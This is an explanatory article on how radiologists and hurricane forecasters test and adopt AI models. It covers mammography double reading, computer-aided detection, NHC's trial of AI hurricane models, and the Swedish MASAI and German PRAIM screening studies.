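# How experts use AI models in radiology and weather forecasting, and who answers for the result

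## How radiology reports and weather forecasts are made

Radiologists are physicians who read X-rays, ultrasound scans and other medical images and report what they believe the images show. Weather forecasters use observations and the output of computer models to predict what the atmosphere will do next. Both professions now work with artificial intelligence (AI) models that have learned from large collections of past cases, and the best of these models match or beat many of their users on measured accuracy. Knowable Magazine reported that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. In hurricane forecasting, a Google DeepMind model beat all other computer guidance on storm track and intensity in its first season of use, according to Freedman's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came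 from an AI model* (2025). It led on track again in the figures to 6 September in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Professionals still issue most results in both fields.

A radiology reading works as a forecast. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, shows shadows rather than cells, so a radiologist who calls a shadow suspicious is predicting that a pathologist will find cancer in a tissue sample (a biopsy). If the radiologist calls the mammogram normal, the prediction is that no cancer will turn up before the woman's next screen. Researchers can check both predictions against later evidence and score them much as they score forecasts of a hurricane's position. The parallel is limited because a tumour confirmed by biopsy was usually already in the breast when the radiologist looked, whereas a hurricane forecast is about something that has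 not happened yet.

### From mammogram to recall

A screening mammogram usually consists of two X-ray views of each breast, one from above and one from the side. The standard practice in Europe is double reading, in which two radiologists read the same mammogram. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) describes this process in BreastScreen Norway, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. The two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give a 1, the screen is negative and the woman hears nothing more until the next round. A score of 2 or higher from either radiologist sends the case to a consensus discussion, where the two decide whether to recall the woman for further examination. If they cannot agree, they consult a third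 radiologist. Settling a disagreement this way is called arbitration.

Double reading works differently in different countries. In Scotland, which screens women every three years, the second reader can look up the first reader's opinion, and a third reader who sees both opinions arbitrates. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, found that second readers there agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves, so the two readings are not fully independent. The 13 Dutch radiologists in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* worked without seeing each other's verdicts, and each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year, compared with about 3,000 for the median radiologist in the Norwegian programme.

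Martiniussen and colleagues followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after a screen. The programme recalled 19,780 of them (4.1%) and found cancer in 3,024. Another 911 women had an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. That count includes 59 cancers diagnosed after a recall had ended in an all-clear. Some interval cancers are not readers' mistakes, since in earlier reviews even radiologists who knew the outcome could see only 20–25% of them on the previous mammogram.

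One of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram normal in 697 of the 3,024 detected cancers, or 23%, so a single reader could have missed them. Double reading alone also increases recalls, because either reader can flag a mammogram, and arbitration reduces them again. In Norway the consensus discussions dismissed 30,242 cases, and 117 of those women had an interval cancer within two years. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, audited the same step in one UK screening unit. Of 815 women whose readers had disagreed, the consensus meetings recalled 312, and 40 of those had cancer.

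De Vries and colleagues note that single reading is the norm in the United States, where one radiologist decides whether to recall the woman. Based on the Norwegian scores, a single reader picked at random from each pair would have missed about 350 of the 3,024 cancers. This is only a rough estimate of the second reading's value, because a radiologist who knows that nobody else will look may mark more cases as suspicious. European researchers have run trials in which an AI model takes over part of the double reading.

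### One cycle at the National Hurricane Center

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of the US National Weather Service, forecasts tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Every six hours, a human forecaster writes an official forecast for each active storm, and the agency issues it under its own name. The forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

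*Advisory Preparation Exercise* (Brown, 2023) lays out the timetable for one cycle, which starts at 1200 UTC, the standard time that weather services share. The forecaster first works out where the storm is and how strong it is. By 1230, two separate offices have sent estimates from satellite images, and an aircraft may be flying through the storm. In Brown's worked case, five estimates of a tropical storm's wind ranged from 35 to 40 knots, and the aircraft and the satellites put its centre in different places. The forecaster chose a position in the middle and noted that the uncertainty was higher than usual.

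At 1245 the forecaster submits these starting values to the supercomputer, and from about 1300 receives guidance, which is any model output used as input to the official forecast. The models' forecasts can differ widely. In Brown's exercise, the wind speeds forecast for 36 hours ahead ranged from 52 to 76 knots, and a tropical storm becomes a hurricane at 64. The forecaster has about an hour to settle the storm's track, intensity and size. At 1400 the forecaster joins a conference call with other Weather Service offices and the Defense Department to settle the watches and warnings for the coast. Forecasters issue a hurricane watch 48 hours before they expect tropical-storm-force winds to arrive, and a hurricane warning 36 hours before. The official forecast is due at 1500, which the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Product Description* gives as 11 a.m. on the US east coast in summer.

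The main US global model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), also starts from the 1200 observations, but its run is not complete until about 1600, an hour after the official forecast has gone out. Forecasters call such a model "late" and call guidance that arrives in time "early". *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround. A program shifts the previous GFS run, from 0600, so that its forecast for 1200 matches the storm's observed position and strength at that time. If the 0600 run put the storm 20 miles too far west at 1200, the program moves the forecast track east to start from the right place. NHC does this with runs up to 12 hours old. The shift corrects the starting point, but it does not use the newer observations to update the winds that steer the storm.

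### The models behind the guidance

A physics-based model starts from current conditions and solves equations of the atmosphere to calculate how wind, heat and moisture will move from one point of a grid to the next. Among global models, the GFS has grid points about 13 km apart and the main European model about 9 km, according to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*. Both need hours on a supercomputer. Regional hurricane models add a much finer grid around the storm, with points less than 2 km apart in some versions. Cangialosi, in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, rates the global models as good for track but not for intensity, and the regional ones as good for intensity but weaker on track.

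An AI weather model learns how the atmosphere evolves by training on past data, mostly "reanalysis", a reconstruction of several decades of the world's weather from all available observations. Like a physics-based model, it starts from current conditions, but it applies the relationships it has learned instead of solving equations of motion, so a run takes minutes. That speed makes it practical to run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions whose spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is. DeepMind's hurricane model averages 50 such runs. Its developers also trained it on records of past hurricanes. In KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), Kate Musgrave, a research scientist at Colorado State University, credits that training for the model's good intensity forecasts. The main drawback of AI models is that forecasters often cannot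 tell why a model produced a given result. But as NHC's Wallace Hogsett points out in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, which makes them more useful together.

Consensus aids exploit this by averaging the forecasts of several models, sometimes with weights and corrections for past errors. If one model puts the storm 40 miles too far left and another 30 miles too far right, their average is only 5 miles off. Averaging also spares the forecaster from guessing which model will do best, since the leader often changes from one season to the next. NHC's simple track consensus averages up to six models, and by June 2026 DeepMind's was one of them. A more elaborate aid, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), combines models based on their past performance and tries to remove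 their known biases. HCCA did not yet include DeepMind's model in June, although CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), from the Colorado State institute where Musgrave works, had announced in April that work to add it was under way. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official forecasts and the leading consensus aids predicted tracks about equally well over the 2023 to 2025 Atlantic seasons, and that the best single model, the European one, trailed both by about five percentage points of skill at most forecast times.

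### How each field keeps score

Skill, in that comparison, has an exact meaning. It is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For hurricane tracks, the error is the distance between the forecast position and the position that NHC settles on after the season. The baseline is a statistical model that uses only the storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official forecasts at a lead time of 48 hours were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, and the baseline was off by 190.6. (Lead time is the time between issuing a forecast or warning and the event.) The skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%.

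Dividing the forecast error by the baseline's error accounts for some seasons being harder to predict than others. Storms were harder to predict in 2025, and the average error of the official 48-hour intensity forecasts rose to 13.7 knots, from 10.0 over the previous five years. The baseline's error rose by a slightly larger proportion, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, so skill increased from 39.4% to 40.7%. Cangialosi and colleagues caution that the baseline is a less useful guide for a single storm than for a whole season.

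A woman either has cancer or does not, so radiologists score mammogram readings with two figures rather than by how far off they are. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, a reader with 80% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity finds 48 of the cancers, misses 12, and recalls about 149 of the 9,940 healthy women. Roughly three in four recalled women are then healthy, even though both percentages sound high. Raising specificity by one percentage point would spare about 99 healthy women a recall, while raising sensitivity by one point would find less than one more cancer on average. The Norwegian counts put the programme's own sensitivity at about 77% and its specificity at about 96.5%.

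Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. NHC tests the calibration of its outlooks for areas of disturbed weather, in which forecasters state the chance that a cyclone will form, in steps of 10%. They made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but in the seven-day outlooks, areas rated at 10–30% turned into cyclones more often than forecast. The Norwegian score from 1 to 5 cannot be tested this way because it ranks suspicion without attaching a percentage to it.

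### Where the two fields differ

Hurricane forecasters can check the first position in a forecast after 12 hours. A radiologist who scores a mammogram as normal may wait two years to learn whether that was correct, and few cases are informative. At the Norwegian rates, someone who reads 3,000 mammograms a year sees about 19 cancers that the programme detects and about 6 that are diagnosed later as interval cancers.

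Different errors also cause different harms. In Norway the interval cancers were larger than the screen-detected ones and had spread to the lymph nodes more often, although part of that gap is probably because fast-growing tumours are more likely to appear between screens. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues point out in *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?* that a needless recall makes the woman anxious and uses up the clinic's time and money.

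| | Screening mammography | Hurricane forecasting at NHC |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Within about six months of a recall; up to two years after a negative reading in Norway | 12 hours for the first forecast position, five days for the last; final check after the season |
| Competing models | None in the Norwegian and Scottish routines described above; about 1,050 cleared AI devices for US radiology as a whole | 12 early track aids in the 2025 Atlantic comparison by Cangialosi and colleagues |
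| Who issues the result | Two readers, with a third if they disagree; usually one radiologist in the United States | A hurricane specialist, in NHC's name, after a call with other offices |
| Cost of a miss | A later diagnosis: median tumour size 19 mm for interval cancers against 13 mm for screen-detected ones, with lymph nodes affected in 40% against 22% | Less time to move people out of the storm's way |
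| Cost of a false alarm | Anxiety for a healthy woman, and clinic time and money | Preparations and evacuations on a coast that the storm spares |

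## Testing a model before experts rely on it

A hospital or a weather agency can test a model in three stages before its experts rely on it. It first runs the model on past cases with known outcomes. It then runs the model on new cases as they arrive, but keeps the output away from anyone making decisions. Finally, it gives the output to the experts as one input among several and checks whether their results improve.

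Testing a model on past cases shows whether it is accurate enough to be worth pursuing and whether it tends to err in one direction. But it can make the model look better than it is if the developers trained it on some of the same cases or picked unusually clear ones. Running the model live on new cases avoids both problems because nobody knows the outcomes yet. It also exposes practical faults, such as results that arrive too late to use. Neither test shows how people will react to the output. A radiologist who sees a computer's mark on a mammogram may call a healthy woman back for more tests, and one who sees no mark may look less carefully. Researchers can only measure those effects once radiologists use the model. In US mammography, most radiologists were using such a system before anyone had good measurements of how it affected their readings.

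### Computer-aided detection in mammography

In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for screening mammograms, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000. *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, describes how it worked. A laser scanner turned the X-ray film into a digital image, and two programs searched it in parallel. One looked for calcifications, specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer, and counted a find only when there were at least three bright spots. The other looked for masses, which it recognised partly by lines radiating from a centre. R2 had trained the system on only several hundred cases. The system marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist decided whether any needed further examination.

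In 2001 US radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of screening mammograms, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. It cost more than $400 million a year.

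The early evidence for CAD came from laboratory tests, in which researchers measured how many cancers it marked in a selected set of mammograms. Cancer is much rarer in real screening. Radiologists find four or five cancers per 1,000 women without CAD, and Lehman and colleagues calculated that they would find about one more with it under the most optimistic estimate, a 20% rise in sensitivity. CAD would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms, which radiologists would have to dismiss while still acting on the mark for the extra cancer.

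In 2007, nine years after the approval, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a large evaluation of CAD in ordinary clinics. They studied 222,135 women screened at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare the same places before and after. Specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the CAD group included only 156 women with cancer, too few to rule out chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, reports the overall finding that CAD made radiologists' readings less accurate, and adds that a follow-up study in 2011 again found more recalls and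 no gain in sensitivity.

Lehman and colleagues addressed two possible objections to these findings, that radiologists were still learning to use CAD and that many of the mammograms were on film. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Only detection of ductal carcinoma in situ increased with CAD. These are abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous.

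In the same data, 107 radiologists read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Because the same radiologists read both sets, the gap cannot come from better radiologists avoiding CAD. One possible reason is that they trusted the absence of a mark. In an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to call a visible abnormality suspicious if CAD had failed to mark it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the sensitivity gap because it comes from a subgroup. At the study's average rate, the 45,990 mammograms these radiologists read without CAD would have included only about 230 cancers.

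Neither of the two large evaluations assigned CAD at random, so unmeasured differences between clinics or patients could explain part of the results. Still, a tool that found many extra cancers should have made some detectable difference across more than 600,000 mammograms. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the 2015 results, Fenton called for an end to the payments, which Medicare had raised 13 years earlier.

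These findings do not settle whether current mammography models help. The developers of MammoScreen, one such model, trained version 2.2 on more than 300,000 mammograms, according to *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening*. But the same problem can occur with a current model if its developers test it without radiologists, on selected images, and hospitals assume that radiologists will do better with it.

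### The National Hurricane Center's trial of AI models

NHC's trial followed the three stages more closely, although the stages overlapped. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) describes an early test on past cases, in which researchers applied NHC's own scoring procedure to four openly available AI models, using northern-hemisphere storms from May to November 2023. The models' track errors were comparable to those of the best operational models, but their intensity errors were larger than those of even the simplest baseline.

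The researchers also tested whether the AI models improved the guidance forecasters already had. Adding the models to a consensus aid for track reduced its error at longer lead times by up to 11%. NHC's five-day track forecasts had been improving by about 2% a year, so the largest reduction was equivalent to more than five years of progress. Adding the models to the intensity consensus did not change its accuracy, despite their large intensity errors.

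For the live stage of testing, NHC needed forecasts of current storms. Under a research agreement between Google and NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, Google supplies forecasts in near-real time and NOAA evaluates each new or updated model. In his interview with the National Weather Service, Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a time of learning about the new tools and building trust in them. He says NHC and its partners verified and tested the tools before using any for operational decisions. NHC's operations chief, Dan Brown, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the center began using AI models in operations in late June 2025. DeepMind's model was still considered experimental that season, so forecasters were using and testing it at the same time.

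The live runs revealed faults that a test on past storms would have missed. Cangialosi and colleagues report that some AI models did not arrive consistently in time for routine use. DeepMind's model was unavailable early in the 2025 season, so NHC's comparison of models leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern North Pacific. The model also changed during the trial when Google updated its hurricane tracker in September, and the forecasts seemed to improve afterwards, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The season's average score therefore mixes results from before and after the update.

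One season is also a small sample. NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but the season had only 13 tropical storms, and forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors. Hurricane Melissa alone increased the GFS's average track error at four to seven days by roughly 20–30%.

NHC could accept this uncertainty because its forecasters had a dozen or so other aids and decided how much weight to give the AI models. It also learned of mistakes within days. US radiologists using CAD, however, usually had one system and might wait a year to learn of a missed cancer. NHC went further in 2026 by adding DeepMind's model to some intensity consensus aids as well as to the track consensus.

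### DeepMind's extra day

DeepMind and its partners published their own test of the model in *Nature* in August 2026, in a paper whose title Google gives as *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI*. Google DeepMind's summary, *WeatherNext* (2026), puts the average gain at about one day, meaning the model's three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The researchers tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found a gain of more than 24 hours for track, intensity and the extent of strong winds. Ferran Alet, who led the model's development, had given a higher figure in October 2025, telling Fortune (2025) that warnings of the same quality could come about a day and a half earlier than with physics-based models.

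Researchers can read such a gain off a graph of average error against lead time. If an older model's position error reaches 100 km at two days and a newer model's reaches 100 km at three, the gain is one day. The newer model makes a hurricane watch more likely to cover the right stretch of coast, but it does not automatically give people there an extra day to prepare, because NHC's 48-hour rule for watches stays the same.

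The gain is also over other models, not over NHC's forecasters, who already combine many models. In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model was only slightly better than NHC's official track forecasts at lead times of 12 to 72 hours, and the forecasters could see its output for much of that season.

Several NHC staff members, including Hogsett and Cangialosi, co-wrote the paper. They know what forecasters need from a model, but their involvement means the paper is not an outside check. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) provides one. The team, from the insurer AXA and French research institutions, compared three AI models with the main European physics-based ensemble. DeepMind's model gave better probability forecasts of a storm's location for 90% of the storms they evaluated in 2025, which supports the claim about track. They found that AI models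 still had limitations on intensity and on the spread of the ensembles.

DeepMind's accuracy on hurricane intensity is harder to explain, because its model uses data spaced 28 km apart. Forecasters had assumed that a model needs a very fine grid to predict a hurricane's winds, since the processes that strengthen a storm take place close to its centre. The company calls the reason for the model's accuracy an open research question. Without an explanation, forecasters have to rely on the model's record, and they need a separate record for each quantity it predicts.

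### Why track and intensity need separate tests

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs both a physics-based global model and an AI one. Local 10 reported that the AI model had smaller track errors across the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific in 2025 than both the physics-based model and the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. It had essentially no skill at forecasting intensity. A forecaster who trusted its wind speeds because its track forecasts were accurate would have made a serious mistake.

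Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that, by the centre's own figures, the AI model's wind forecasts for storms around the world in 2025 were too low by almost 29 knots on average. With an error of that size, a 90-knot hurricane would be forecast as a 61-knot tropical storm. When storms intensified rapidly, meaning their maximum winds rose by at least 30 knots within 24 hours, the average error was about 70 knots.

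They blame both the grid and the training. The grid points are about 28 km apart, too far to capture a storm's inner core. The training favours forecasts with a small average error. When the exact position of the strongest winds is uncertain, predicting a smooth, weak storm gives a smaller error than predicting a sharp, strong one in slightly the wrong place, so the model learns to smooth storms out. The grid cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's model uses similar spacing and predicts intensity well. Musgrave and Local 10 both credit that model's training on past hurricanes.

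The centre's physics-based model also did badly on intensity in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues found that it had little or no skill in the Atlantic and none in the eastern North Pacific. The reasons are different, because this model does not learn from past data to smooth storms. Its 9-km grid is too coarse for the core of a hurricane.

The centre's researchers and colleagues at the University of Cambridge then tried to correct the AI model's errors without rebuilding it. They trained a second AI system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the errors in intensity from the first model's forecasts of the storm and the surrounding atmosphere. Subtracting the predicted error gives a corrected forecast. They tested the correction on storms from 2025, which they had kept out of the training. The average bias shrank from almost 29 knots too low to about 2, and the error in rapid intensification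 fell from 70 knots to about 23. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corrected forecasts were competitive with the best operational forecasts at lead times from 12 hours to seven days.

By August 2026 the correction had been tested mainly on past cases. The centre planned to run it in real time next and evaluate it with specialist forecasters from its member states. All the systems in the comparison underestimated the peak of some rapidly intensifying storms.

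A model can score well on intensity overall and still have a weakness that matters to forecasters. In 2025 DeepMind's ensemble was the best model at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but it did poorly at shorter lead times, according to figures from NOAA's Mark DeMaria that Local 10 published. A forecaster might reasonably use it to raise an early concern about a storm, then give more weight to other guidance as the storm approaches.

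### What forecasters want to know

Forecasters ask for this kind of detail. Between April 2022 and April 2023, developers of an AI model for short-range rain forecasts held 16 online meetings with South Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences and consulted outside experts. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) reports that the forecasters wanted to know the model's typical errors for each type of rainfall, so they could decide when to use it, and how reliable the forecast was for each location. They also wanted to see the early signs behind a forecast of growing storm clouds, so they could watch those places more closely.

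Researchers can't answer any of these questions from an average score. They can answer the first and much of the third by sorting a model's past errors by weather type and place, if they have enough cases of each. The second is harder to answer because it concerns the model's reasons. Hogsett says research on this is under way and expects a more complete answer in a few years.

*From Binary to Bilingual* (2025), which describes the US National Weather Service's AI translation programme, draws on research by Wirz and colleagues from the same year. They advise considering both the AI system and its user when judging whether the system is trustworthy. A hurricane specialist with an hour to write a forecast may need different evidence about a model than a researcher studying last year's storms. This is one reason to let forecasters work with a model during its trial instead of just sending them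 the scores at the end.

### Checking the threshold at each hospital

Mammography models usually give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a mammogram counts as suspicious. MammoScreen, for example, scores findings from 1 to 10 and displays scores of 7 or more in red. A threshold that worked well in the developer's tests may work badly elsewhere, because scanners differ in how they produce and process images. *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening* tested MammoScreen only on images from one manufacturer's machines at two US sites, although the developers had trained it on images from five manufacturers' machines.

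The usual summary of a model's accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), cannot reveal this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks the mammograms. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose no mammogram had scored a 10, and a new scanner raised every score by one point. The ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but every mammogram that used to score 6 would now score 7 and be in the red. If that lowered specificity from 95% to 90%, a hospital screening 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, would have 994 false alarms instead of 497.

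The AUC varies widely as well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, combined the results of many tests and found an average AUC of about 0.89. In a new setting, the AUC would probably fall between 0.73 and 0.96. Neither the year of a test nor its design explained the variation. The review concludes that a screening programme cannot assume the average applies to it and should test the model locally.

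Even if a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share of flagged patients who have the disease depends on how common it is in the population. With 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 9% of flagged women have cancer if the rate is 6 per 1,000, but fewer than 5% do if it is 3 per 1,000. A flag should therefore worry a radiologist less in the second population.

A hospital can check a threshold by running the model on its own past mammograms, including those of women who later had interval cancers. It should then run the model on new mammograms without showing radiologists the scores, and repeat the check after changing scanners or updating the software. False alarms are easy to measure this way because almost all the women are healthy, but missed cancers are much harder to measure because there are so few cancers. If the model flags 48 of 60 cancers in a sample of 10,000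 women, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 68% to 88%. A single hospital would notice a jump in false alarms within weeks but could take years to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity, so hospitals with similar scanners and patients have good reason to pool their results.

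## Deciding which cases go to the model, the expert or both

A hospital that has tested a model and set its threshold still has to decide how much of the reading to hand over. In a double-reading programme, the model can replace the second reader. It can also triage mammograms to one radiologist or two, or clear those it rates as normal without a radiologist seeing them. Radiologists can instead do all the reading themselves and consult the model when they choose, or have it draft reports for them to edit.

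Using the model as second reader changes the routine least, because disagreements still go to arbitration. Its opinion is also more independent than a second reader's in Scotland, where second readers can look up the first reader's verdict. But a model that flags many healthy women moves work from reading to arbitration. Triage reserves the second radiologist for the mammograms most likely to show cancer. Letting the model clear normal mammograms saves the most work, since nobody has to open them.

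Letting radiologists consult the model is the easiest arrangement to introduce, but it saves time only if they read faster with it. Having the model draft the report saves writing time, and Knowable Magazine mentions this as one way AI makes physicians more efficient. Drafting probably helps more with a chest CT scan, whose report may cover several organs, than with a screening mammogram, for which Norwegian radiologists record a score from 1 to 5. The radiologist still has to check the images for anything the draft leaves out.

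Researchers have also tried adding a model to the usual two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this approach in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study from 2023. Mammograms above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This gives the screening programme another chance to find a cancer, but two radiologists still have to read every mammogram.

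The table below compares the human readings that each arrangement needs for 100,000 mammograms, before any arbitration.

| Arrangement | Human readings | Who can still find a cancer that the model rates as low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading, with or without a model to consult or to draft reports | 200,000 | Two radiologists |
| Model as third reader | 200,000 | Two radiologists |
| Model sets the number of readers, and 90% of mammograms get one | 110,000 | One radiologist |
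| Model as second reader | 100,000 | One radiologist |
| Model clears 57% alone, and two radiologists read the rest | 86,000 | Nobody, until symptoms appear or the next screen |

The triage figure is the sum of 90,000 single readings and 20,000 readings for the 10,000 mammograms that two radiologists see. This is 45% less than full double reading. The saving cannot exceed 50% as long as a person reads every mammogram, so a programme can save more only by letting the model clear some mammograms without a human reader.

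### The Swedish trial of triage

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme. It took place at four sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis.

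In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read the high-risk ones. About 90% of the mammograms had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers, including when they read alone.

The main question was whether women would have more interval cancers if most mammograms had only one human reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the answer after two years of follow-up. The table combines its results with detection and workload figures from the trial's earlier paper, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

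| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |
| Screen readings | | | 44.2% fewer with AI |

Screening in the AI group therefore found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. But the result for interval cancers needs careful interpretation because MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin that the researchers fix in advance. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate at least 1.2 times the rate with standard screening.

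The trial passed narrowly, as the upper end of the 95% interval (the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well) was 1.18. The standard rate was 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, so the interval runs from about 62 fewer cancers per 100,000 with AI to about 32 more. This makes a large increase unlikely, but it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, or even that the two rates are equal. With a margin of 10%, the trial would have failed. The margin depends on how much extra risk a programme would accept in exchange for less reading.

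The types of interval cancer are mildly reassuring. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the control group (75 against 89) and fewer that had reached at least stage T2 (38 against 48), which usually means a tumour more than 2 cm across. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger, but it depends on which cancers are worth finding. Interval cancers count as misses, so the AI group's sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the AI group had found the same 6.4 cancers per 1,000 but had the control group's interval cancer rate, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, so about two-thirds of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

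Some of those extra cancers might never have caused symptoms. Detecting them, called overdiagnosis, raises measured sensitivity but exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. The next screen might have caught many of the other six at a later stage, and some might never have done harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But MASAI was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths, as Sánchez points out. If AI mainly brings diagnoses forward, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers found at their next screen.

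The trial both removed the second reader from most mammograms and gave the remaining reader the software's help, so its results also cannot show how much each change contributed. A hospital that adopted the triage without the help could not count on finding more cancers.

### The German study in which radiologists chose

Germany's PRAIM study tested letting radiologists choose when to use an AI model. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the authors worked for Vara, which makes the AI system.

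Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could use Vara's software or their usual program. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning showed where to look again. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used the software. Both used it for only 107,769 of the 260,739 women in that group.

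After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were almost the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The safety net warned radiologists about 2,233 mammograms, and they changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers did not yet know how many women had cancer among those whose warnings the radiologists rejected.

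These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because the radiologists did not choose at random which mammograms to read in Vara's software. They could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before they opened a mammogram. Some read the tagged ones quickly in Vara's software, then switched to their usual program for the rest. They switched because Vara's software lacked a synchronised zoom for much of the study, and annotations did not transfer well between programs when colleagues met to discuss a case. This switching left the control group with a larger share of suspicious mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias" and had to change their planned analysis.

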